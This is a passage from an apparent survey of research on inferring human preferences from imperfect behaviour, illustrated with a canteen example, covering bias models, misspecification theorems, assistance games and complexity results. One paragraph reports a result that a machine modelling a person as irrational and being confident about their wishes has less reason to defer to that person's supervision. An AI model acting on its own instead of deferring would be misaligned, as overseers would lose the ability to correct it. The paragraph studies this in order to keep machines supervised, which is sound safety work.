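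The method of Evans and colleagues takes a map and a series of actions as input. It calculates how probable the actions are for each agent in a grid of possible agents, which differ in their utilities, beliefs, *k*, noise and degree of foresight, and then applies Bayes' rule. Under this method, Maya's use of the back stairs is evidence that she wants to avoid the cake, whereas a model that allows only noise would treat it as an unexplained mistake.

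In the main test, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café. This is close to an even split, so the experiment shows at most that people don't simply count visits. A second experiment gives better support. Its 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate information and had earlier seemed to prefer the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation both when the agent gave in to the doughnuts and when it took a detour around them. Other participants, who did not know what the agent believed, more often explained the same routes by false beliefs, for example that the agent had not realised a closer doughnut shop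 was open.

### The cost of thinking

People also choose badly because finding the best option takes effort. Resource-rational models assume that people keep thinking only as long as the expected improvement in their choice is worth more than the effort. Suppose the canteen has two new dishes, and each is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to Maya. She can expect 0.5 if she picks blindly and 0.75 if she reads both lists of ingredients first, so she reads them only if she values avoiding the effort at less than 0.25. If she values it at 0.3, she picks at random, and an observer who uses the Boltzmann formula concludes that she is indifferent. The observer could discover her preference by reading the lists aloud to her and seeing what she orders.

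In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas trace this error to the formula, in which the probability of an action depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to work out. Calculating exactly how much thought a decision deserves can be harder than making the decision, so the models researchers fit to behaviour usually put a simpler limit on the person's search.

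One such limit is that people plan only part of the way to a goal before acting. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that draws a random limit on how many situations it will examine, searches up to that limit, carries out the resulting partial plan, and then plans again. To infer the agent's goal, an observer needs a description of the environment, a list of possible goals and the agent's actions so far. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends a plan only when that plan runs out, and gives more weight to hypotheses that fit what the agent does next.

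Modeling the agent as a short-sighted planner lets the observer learn from its failures. In one maze, three gems lie behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and then can't reach the gem. No agent that had planned the whole route would do this, but a short-sighted agent that wanted the blue gem might, and the method correctly infers that goal.

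Eight people also judged the agent's goal at various points on ten routes. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the method's probabilities, compared with 0.51 for a method based on Boltzmann rationality. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. After three quarters of each route through mazes of this kind, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method ranked the right goal first in 74% of cases. The Boltzmann method did so in 80%, but only because it was given the states that the routes would visit. Even with that information, it gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.42, against 0.61 for the planning model. Without it, the Boltzmann method did no better than chance, because its calculations took too long to finish and not because its psychological assumptions were wrong. Many of the routes also came from the same planning model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method assumes,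 though the method still ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases on routes from five people.

Jacob and colleagues make the amount of thinking itself one of the unknowns. If person *i* thinks for *b* steps with probability $p_i(b)$, the probability of an action is

$$P_i(a\mid s)=\sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s;R)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that results from *b* steps of thought about the reward *R*. The observer supplies a search algorithm that people might be using, and fits the rewards and the probabilities $p_i$ to their behaviour. This is affordable when the algorithm can stop at any time with a usable answer, because a run of 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller number.

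Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents that searched a maze 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They attributed the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The method therefore learned the agents' limits much better than their goals, even though the agents were built to the model's exact specification.

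The method's gains on human data were small. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method identified the colour 84.0% of the time when players were grouped by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves when players were grouped by rating, compared with 43.77% for a rival model that adjusts how players explore moves. The inferred amount of thinking rose with the players' ratings and with the time they had for each move, so it seems to measure something real. But because all chess players want to win, chess can test a model of human limits but not whether the model helps to infer preferences.

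### People who are still learning

Maya may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much she enjoys it. In the simplest case, she faces the same choice repeatedly, such as which dish to order.

Suppose the observer knows only that Maya's average regret per lunch shrinks towards zero. It can learn to order well for her by always repeating her last order, which keeps its total regret to at most one lunch's worth more than hers. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values each dish. Once she has settled on soup, which is worth 2 to her, her orders can be the same whether curry is worth 1.9 or nothing. In the worst case, the observer's total error in estimating these values therefore grows in proportion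 to the number of lunches.

If Maya's choices instead converge on Boltzmann rationality with a known β, she will keep occasionally ordering the worse dishes, at rates that depend on their value. An observer can then learn the values, up to a constant, from the average frequencies of her past orders. As with comparisons, noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones only if the observer knows the form of the noise.

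### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They trained it until its policies matched the demonstrators'. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward for a new map until the network reproduced what the demonstrator did there.

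The experiments used 8,000 small grid worlds and simulated demonstrators who were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, each with and without noise. One version of the method was given the true rewards in 7,000 of the worlds. Another was given none, but started from a network that imitated an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the reward a machine could earn by using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over all demonstrators.

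| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the assumption that people are roughly competent, the method learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrators wanted, yet it predicted their actions better than any other method. In new grids, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal, so a developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned almost nothing useful about preferences.

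The learned planner was also less accurate than an exact algorithm. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planner led to 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards led to 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Neural networks have improved so much since 2019 that the loss might be much smaller today, but a better network would not provide the assumption missing from the last row.

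### Which errors are harmless

No model of Maya will be exactly right, so an observer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data who looks for a reward under which the assumed model would produce the observed policy. An error in the model is harmless if every reward the observer could find this way is equivalent to the true one. Under their weaker standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one, they must also rank all policies in the same order.

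| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Reward plus a bonus for varied choices | No simple description | Only a wrong weight for the bonus |

Maya's weakness for sugar fails the condition for Boltzmann rationality because she takes the worse dish more often than the better one. Most harmless errors are harmless only by the weaker standard. Suppose curry is worth 3 to her, soup 1 and salad 0, and she orders them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 infers values of 1.61, 1.39 and 0, and correctly serves curry. But if the canteen has only soup and the closed box, which is equally likely to hold curry or salad, the observer values the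 box at 0.80 and serves soup, even though the box is worth 1.5 to Maya and soup only 1.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what each action leads to. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that Maya ignores the future. Under that assumption, her choices don't depend on how pleasant the day after a curry is, so the observer could add a reward of 10 to every such day and still fit her choices. A machine that planned ahead with this reward would order curry every day. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

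These theorems treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, however small the difference. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but left this for later work. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) returns to the effect of errors in the model.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is slightly wrong. Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, such as how much soup Maya ladles into her bowl. For any model and any record of her behaviour, there is a possible Maya who differs from the model by as little as we like, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than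 half of the largest possible.

The proof uses a bias chosen to fit the recorded data. Suppose the machine has seen Maya take 312 grams of soup and infers that she loves soup. Maya could have a bias that, only if she hated soup, would give her a strong tendency to take 312 grams, to within a tiny fraction of a gram. This range is so narrow that her overall behaviour would hardly differ from the model, but her taking 312 grams would be strong evidence that she hates soup. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely because the bias has to match the exact amounts that the machine happened to record.

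Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each choice is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as a taste gets stronger, the probability of a given choice can rise and then fall, but cannot rise again. If θ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, and *c* > 0 measures how sharply the logarithm of the probability curves, then

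$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

The right side contains the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here Maya's real policy $\pi^*$ and the modelled policy $\tilde\pi$. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so more accurate models of people give tighter guarantees.

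The guarantees can still be weak. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. If two dishes have rewards of up to 3 and the observer takes a discount factor of 0.8 to be 0.9, their formula gives a bound of 60, which is too large to be informative. They also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which excludes potential shaping, the source of much of the difficulty in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

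In one experiment, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted from a model of a near-optimal pilot to one that imitated these players. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the researchers knew its true value.

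### When irrationality helps

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more from that person than from someone perfectly rational. For example, in the canteen where curry spoils the next day, a patient Maya orders soup under both the original and the shaped reward. If she thought only of today's lunch, the observer could tell from a single order which reward she had.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about the reward (0.004 units of information). A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. Watching this driver gave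 0.70 units, about as much as ruling out half the possibilities. Chan and colleagues also tested several biases at various strengths in 20 random environments. At some strength, each bias revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, except one modelled on people's uneven sensitivity to gains and losses.

The benefit depends on a correct model. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. But an approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

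### Forced choices

The way preferences are elicited can make people appear irrational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look boundedly rational to a machine. If she picks at random each time, she will sometimes reverse her earlier choice, and the machine will classify the reversal as a mistake. Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually require such a choice, without offering "I can't compare them" as an answer.

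Maya had this difficulty with cello and Greek lessons. Suppose a machine repeatedly makes her choose between two options. She picks the cello over Greek half the time, whether or not the Greek lessons come with a free dictionary, but she always prefers Greek with the dictionary to Greek without it. No Boltzmann model fits these answers, because the first two comparisons imply that all three options are equally good and the third implies that they are not. If the machine offers each comparison equally often, the best-fitting model predicts that she will turn down the free dictionary 18% of the time, though she never does, and that she will choose Greek with the dictionary over the cello 68% of the time, though she has no preference between them.

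This could affect whether the machine leaves decisions to Maya. In a simple model of a machine that can act on its own or let a person decide, the machine has less reason to defer if it models the person as irrational and has little uncertainty about what they want. Benavoli and colleagues show that with a boundedly rational person, the machine will remain under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about the person's utility. They also propose letting it represent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't mistake hesitation like Maya's for an error.

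### What better psychology could repair

Psychologists can measure many of the quantities these models need, such as how steeply people discount the future, how far ahead they plan and what they believe about their surroundings. They can also test whether a person's biases stay the same across tasks, as Shah and colleagues' method requires. Such experiments work best when researchers already know what people are trying to achieve, as in chess or the landing game. A machine given the results could avoid many of the errors above, including using the wrong discount factor and concluding that someone who skips the list of ingredients doesn't care what is in the food.

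In the rest of life, nobody has an independent record of people's rewards to check a model against. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason to simulate people instead of observing them, since a researcher who relied on people's own reports could make the same wrong assumption when inferring rewards and when testing the inference. Evans and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use agreement with human observers as evidence, but this agreement shows only that a model's assumptions match those people usually make about one another.

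Even a perfect account of how Maya chooses would not show which of her valuations a machine should serve. She values salad more at breakfast and cake more at the counter. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities, 2 for salad and 1 for cake, as her real preferences, so their model gives priority to her breakfast valuation. Many people would agree, and Maya's detour by the back stairs suggests that she would too. But someone else might regard an unplanned slice of cake as one of the pleasures of life and their breakfast resolutions as the mistake. Measuring *k* more precisely would help predict both people's lunches, but it would not show which of their valuations is mistaken.

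## The computing time that inference and assistance need

Even if Maya's utility function is computable, the machine's model of her choices is right, and the evidence is enough to identify what she wants, the machine still has to infer her preferences from her behavior and choose how to help while it is unsure of them, all before lunch. Both tasks take impractically long in the worst case, and no program can solve the most general version of the problem of choosing how to help.

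### Planning with a hidden preference

If the machine knew Maya's reward function, it could plan her lunches as a Markov decision process. Fast algorithms find the best policy for any such process with a manageable number of states. If the machine cannot observe part of the state, such as whether she likes curry, the process becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The machine then keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Planning is harder because the best action may depend on everything the machine has seen. The machine may also do better overall by serving a worse lunch today to learn something useful for next week.

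*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that, with no limit on the number of steps, no program can determine for every POMDP whether some policy achieves a total reward above a given amount. The proof builds on an older result about devices that move at random between finitely many states as they read symbols. No program can decide, for every such device, whether it accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that acts without observing anything faces the same problem, because its whole plan is a string of actions.

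Discounting makes an approximate answer computable, as it did for the wish about the button. If each lunch is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, looking 66 lunches ahead gives the total to within 0.01. The exact question remains undecidable, because the best possible total may equal the threshold, and a program cannot in general recognise a tie. Madani and colleagues prove that without discounting, even the approximate question is undecidable.

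Limiting the number of steps also makes the exact question decidable, but deciding it can still take a long time. With two dishes and two possible reactions from Maya, 66 lunches have $4^{66}$ possible histories, or about $5\times10^{39}$. Under such a limit, deciding whether some policy beats a given value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. According to Leike and Hutter, the problem stays this hard even if the agent's actions never change the hidden state, as is the case for a machine whose only uncertainty is about Maya's fixed tastes.

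### Games with a shared reward

So far Maya has behaved the same way whatever the machine does, but she may adapt to it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game, now often called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

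One of their examples, adapted here to the canteen, shows why the person's best behaviour changes. Maya values a portion of curry at 0.52 and a portion of soup at 0.48. She cooks two portions while the machine watches, and then it cooks either 90 portions of one dish or 50 of each. If she cooks two portions of curry, her favourite, the machine infers that she prefers curry and cooks 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she cooks one of each, her own portions are worth 0.04 less, but a machine that interprets her cooking as teaching will infer that she values the dishes about equally and cook 50 of each, for a total of 51. An observer who assumed she was cooking only for herself would misread this choice.

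Finding the best pair of policies for two agents who see different things is in general NEXP-complete, which is worse than PSPACE-complete. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the difficulty by counting policies. With two actions and two possible observations each day, each agent has $2^{31}$ policies for a five-day week, so there are about $4.6\times10^{18}$ pairs. NEXP-complete problems provably have no fast algorithm, which is only conjectured for NP-hard problems.

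Assistance games are easier than this because Maya's only private information is her reward function, which is fixed at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every such game reduces to a POMDP for one imaginary coordinator, who does not know what Maya wants. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the machine and a rule for Maya, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". Maya follows the rule, everyone sees what she adds, and the coordinator updates its belief about what she wants. Each hidden state combines a world state with a possible reward function, and the best policy for the POMDP gives the best pair of policies for Maya and the machine.

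If Maya has 4 possible actions and 10 possible wishes, the coordinator has $4^{10}$ rules, more than a million, to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this factor from the computation. Its algorithm plans backwards from the last step, so at each earlier step it already has the machine's response to anything Maya might do. It can therefore calculate what she would do under each wish without trying all the rules. In the paper's tests, this made exact solutions faster by several orders of magnitude. The method also works if Maya is not perfectly rational, provided that her choices depend in a known way on the values of her options, as in the Boltzmann model. The remaining problem is still a POMDP, with all the difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

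If the machine has to act before Maya speaks, that difficulty remains even when she can state her whole reward function at once. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models this case as a POMDP as well.

### Help that is nearly the best

An assistant's task can be hard even if the world contains no chance and only the person's goal is hidden. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that this task is PSPACE-complete. They turn a logical formula of the form "for all $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for all $x_3$ ..." into a helping task. The person sets the "for all" variables by tossing coins, and the assistant sets the others. The person's secret goal is to make one particular clause true. The assistant can guarantee success only if the whole formula is true, and deciding whether it is true is PSPACE-complete.

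Fern and colleagues call such tasks pathological, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Actions usually reveal more than this. Someone who wants soup, for example, usually walks towards it. Fern and colleagues therefore also study an easier kind of task, in which the assistant can only make offers, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder on a computer. The person is competent without help, accepts every useful offer and loses nothing by ignoring a useless one.

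Finding the best sequence of offers is still PSPACE-complete if the world involves chance, but the assistant can do well with a simple rule. It always makes the offer that would suit the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their probability. Each time the person rejects an offer and does something else, at least half of that weight is eliminated. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the person will therefore reject at most nine offers, however long the task. In some tasks no assistant can average fewer than about five rejections, so even unlimited computing could not improve much on the simple rule there. The guarantee assumes that wrong offers do no harm, so it would not cover a machine that cooks the wrong lunch and leaves Maya to eat it.

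Another shortcut is to plan as if all uncertainty will disappear after one step. This is usually too optimistic, since it gives the machine no reason to gather information later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this assumption can be exactly right in an assistance game. If Maya and the machine can each work out the same way of matching her goals to first actions, with a different action for each goal, the machine will know her goal once she has acted. They then face an ordinary decision process with nothing hidden.

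Even when the uncertainty lasts, planning may be easier than the number of states suggests. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong find that the difficulty of planning in discounted POMDPs depends on how many clearly different beliefs the agent could reach. Similar beliefs have similar values, so a program can calculate the value of one and reuse it for its neighbours. In one of their benchmarks, a robot searches for a moving target. There are 870 states, but the robot always knows its own position, so its uncertainty is mostly about which of 29 places the target is in. Their program solved this problem in less than five seconds.

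A machine that can observe everything except Maya's tastes has the same advantage. If she has only two possible tastes, its belief is a single probability, and about 100 sample beliefs are enough for every possible belief to be within 0.005 of one of them. With 20 possible tastes, Hsu and colleagues' general bound on the number of samples rises above $10^{66}$ at similar precision. Most of these beliefs might never arise under a good policy, but a program has to discover which ones do. Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the best value can be NP-hard even when the best policy leads to few beliefs. If someone supplies a list of beliefs that covers those few, the calculation is fast again.

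### An assistant with $10^{400}$ possible goals

A method that lists every possible goal would not work for an assistant that helps people build houses. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained such an assistant in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan for the house. The building area has 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten types of block, so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

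The assistant uses a neural network that predicts, for each cell, how likely each type of block is in the finished house. This takes 11,000 probabilities, whereas a full belief would need one for every possible house. The network also predicts what the person will do next. A search program uses both predictions to try out sequences of actions, and the network learns from the results. A standard reinforcement learning method that didn't separate predicting from planning barely helped the person. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

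The table compares the assistant with a network trained to imitate an expert helper. The first two columns of figures come from tests with a simulated builder, and the last comes from people who built the same house with different assistants.

| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | People's rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | |
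| Imitates an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | 4.0 |

The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others. In a separate test, it helped just as much with the search switched off, so most of the computing can take place during training.

This is good evidence that useful help does not require an exact solution. But the method is not guaranteed to come close to the best policy, and the task was easier than helping people in real life. The builders had a complete plan on their screens, so they knew exactly what they wanted and their goal never changed. The assistant also trained with a simulated person, modelled on only 18 recorded sessions with five people. A faster search would not correct the errors described earlier for someone whose biases differ from the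 simulated person's.

### Inferring several goals at once

The machine's belief about Maya's goals can itself be hard to calculate. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble, then sees him put back a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. A well-known psychological model by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum explains such judgements as planning in reverse, using Bayes' rule in the same way as Evans and colleagues' method. Blokpoel finds that the versions Baker and colleagues tested on people are fast to compute, but that a more general version, in which someone can pursue several goals at once, is NP-hard.

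If Maya may or may not have each of 30 goals, there are over a billion possible combinations, and the goals can interact. One of her actions may make sense only if she is hungry or in a hurry, and another only if she is not in a hurry or wants company. Each action works like a clause in a logical formula, so finding a set of goals that explains all her actions means satisfying every clause, as in 3-SAT. Blokpoel warns that approximation does not generally avoid this difficulty, because approximating the most probable explanation is also intractable.

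Yet people infer one another's goals in a moment. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for features of everyday situations that could explain this speed. Inference is fast if each goal can take few values and either of two other conditions holds. The first is that the person pursues few goals at once, since a program can then check every combination. The second is that one explanation is much more probable than the rest. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, connect these results to social customs.

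Other restrictions help less. Observing fewer actions is not known to help by itself, because even a short series can have a huge number of explanations. Having everyone share the same goals isn't enough either, since the shared list may be very long. Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that habits and rituals help by limiting how many goals people pursue together. For instance, nearly everyone in a canteen queue at noon mainly wants lunch.

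If there are infinitely many possible goals, a program can't check them all, even when a person pursues only one at a time. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes sampling a limited number of plausible goals and testing those against the person's actions. This saves time, but the program can't infer a goal that never appears among its samples.

### The fewest rankings that explain a record

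A program can quickly check whether a single ranking without ties explains a finite list of choices by looking for cycles like those the Strong Axiom forbids. If Maya picks soup from the full menu but curry when only the salad has run out, no single ranking fits, because it would have to place soup above curry and curry above soup, which is a cycle.

She may have two rankings, one for days when she is dieting and one for other days. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proved in 2010 that finding the smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices is intractable if the record can contain any choices from any menus. The program has to divide the choices into groups that contain no cycles, and there are more than 500 billion ways to split 40 choices into two groups. Without a limit on the number of rankings, finding an explanation is easy, because one ranking for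 each dish, with that dish at the top, fits every possible record. But that explanation is no help in predicting her next lunch.

In 2011, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved that if any utility function explains a finite record of a consumer's purchases, then so does one that a program can maximise quickly. No such record can therefore show that Maya is solving a hard problem when she shops. The result addresses an apparent objection to the theory that consumers maximise utility, which is that choosing the best set of goods within a budget can be NP-hard. It also strengthens Richter and Wong's result that a finite record of consistent purchases always fits a computable utility function.

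A machine can therefore fit every such record using only utility functions that are easy to maximise, though it may again pick the wrong function and mispredict what Maya buys at new prices. The result also assumes that one utility function explains her purchases, so it does not help if explaining them requires two rankings.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Their result, the Ingenia theorem, is about learning human behaviour from examples. If it held for real people, no practical machine could learn to predict Maya's behaviour, let alone infer what she wants.

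The formal problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, gives a learner examples of situations and behaviours drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In each situation *s*, there is a set $B_s$ of behaviours that a person might show, out of a set $B$ of all possible ones. The learner has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length, for which

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\bigl[A(s)\in B_s\bigr]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

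where *n* is the length of a situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If a customer might plausibly order two of the canteen's ten dishes, guessing is right 20% of the time. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The learner may even fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success does not shrink faster than that either. An impossibility proof for such an undemanding task would be very strong.

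The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. Given examples labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast learner for AI-by-Learning would make this easy, because one could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. If a program clearly beat chance, the first case would hold, and if none did, the second almost certainly would. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learner can exist.

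Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that this argument needs a learner that works on every distribution, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from anywhere. A machine that learns about people needs to work only on human situations and behaviours, which are highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The appendix of van Rooij and colleagues' paper requires the learner to work on every distribution, and Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work for that version. But the proof then shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which Leslie Valiant had already shown in 1984.

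Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people. If human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same proof would show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. In the canteen example, if soup is a plausible order in half of all situations, a program that always answers "soup" is right 50% of the time, far above the 20% from guessing. Success on one task cannot refute a theorem about how computing time grows as situations get longer, but it does show that the distributions in the proof are a poor guide to that task.

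One might try to repair the proof by concentrating on behaviour that is hard to predict. People can carry out algorithms, so some of their behaviour may be as hard to learn as an arbitrary program. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the written steps may make learning easier. One can always choose data that defeat a learner, such as messages encrypted with a secret key that is used only once, but a defender of the proof would have to explain why failure on those data matters. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would have to allow for learners whose design happens to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

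Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI systems built in the near future "decoys" at best, and have continued to argue that such systems cannot reliably approximate human cognition in every domain. A Radboud University news item on van Rooij and Guest's criticism of AI models as explanations of the mind includes a comparison to tide tables, which predicted ebb and flood long before anyone knew what caused them. This is a fair objection to treating a successful predictor as a theory of the mind, but the Ingenia theorem is about prediction, not explanation, and requires only slightly better prediction than chance. By late 2026, language models trained on human writing hold conversations, write software and imitate people's answers on a wide range of subjects. They still make mistakes that no person would, so the claim about reliability in every domain remains open to argument, though the theorem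 lends it little support.

### Hard cases and typical cases

If a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, then under the usual conjectures every algorithm for it is slow or wrong on some inputs. The hardness proof does not establish how often those inputs occur in a canteen. Fern and colleagues' hardest tasks require a person whose actions hide the goal until the end, and Blokpoel's require many interacting goals. People understand each other quickly, which is evidence that everyday cases are easier, since these theorems apply to brains too. A brain may rely on assumptions that are usually right and fail in the cases where they are wrong.

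Inferring preferences can be hard in typical cases too. Suppose Maya chooses lunch by encrypting the date with a secret key and using the first digit of the result. Her rule is a short program, and a record of enough lunches would determine the key, but if the cipher is good, no known method can find the key in a reasonable time. Nobody would choose lunch this way by accident, but someone could do it to keep a machine from learning their preferences, and the machine's success with other people would not help it.

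Evidence about typical cases also applies only to cases like those tested. AssistanceZero helped with houses it had never seen, but they came from the same collection as its training houses. A machine that does well in ordinary canteens may still be slow, or guess badly, when helping Maya plan a wedding on a fixed budget for guests with allergies and feuds, a task in which many goals interact.

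## The data and communication that preference learning needs

A fast computer cannot make up for a lack of evidence about Maya. How much evidence a machine needs depends largely on which preferences it considers, and for many families of preferences, learning theory gives the amount in advance. These results assume that Maya's answers reflect what she wants. If nobody knows how rational she is, her preferences remain ambiguous no matter how much data the machine has.

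### Questions that any answers would fit

Suppose Maya has an ideal amount of soup and always prefers the bowl that comes closer to it. If the machine offers her 200 or 400 millilitres, her choice shows whether her ideal is below or above the midpoint, 300. One question can get either answer, but two questions can't get every combination. If the midpoints are 300 and 350, she can't choose the smaller bowl first and the larger one second, because her ideal would have to be both below 300 and above 350.

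The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (VC dimension) of a family of preferences is the largest number of questions for which every combination of answers fits some preference in the family. For Maya's soup it is 1. If the dimension is high, the machine can find a preference that fits a long record of answers whatever Maya says, so a good fit is weak evidence that it has found her preference.

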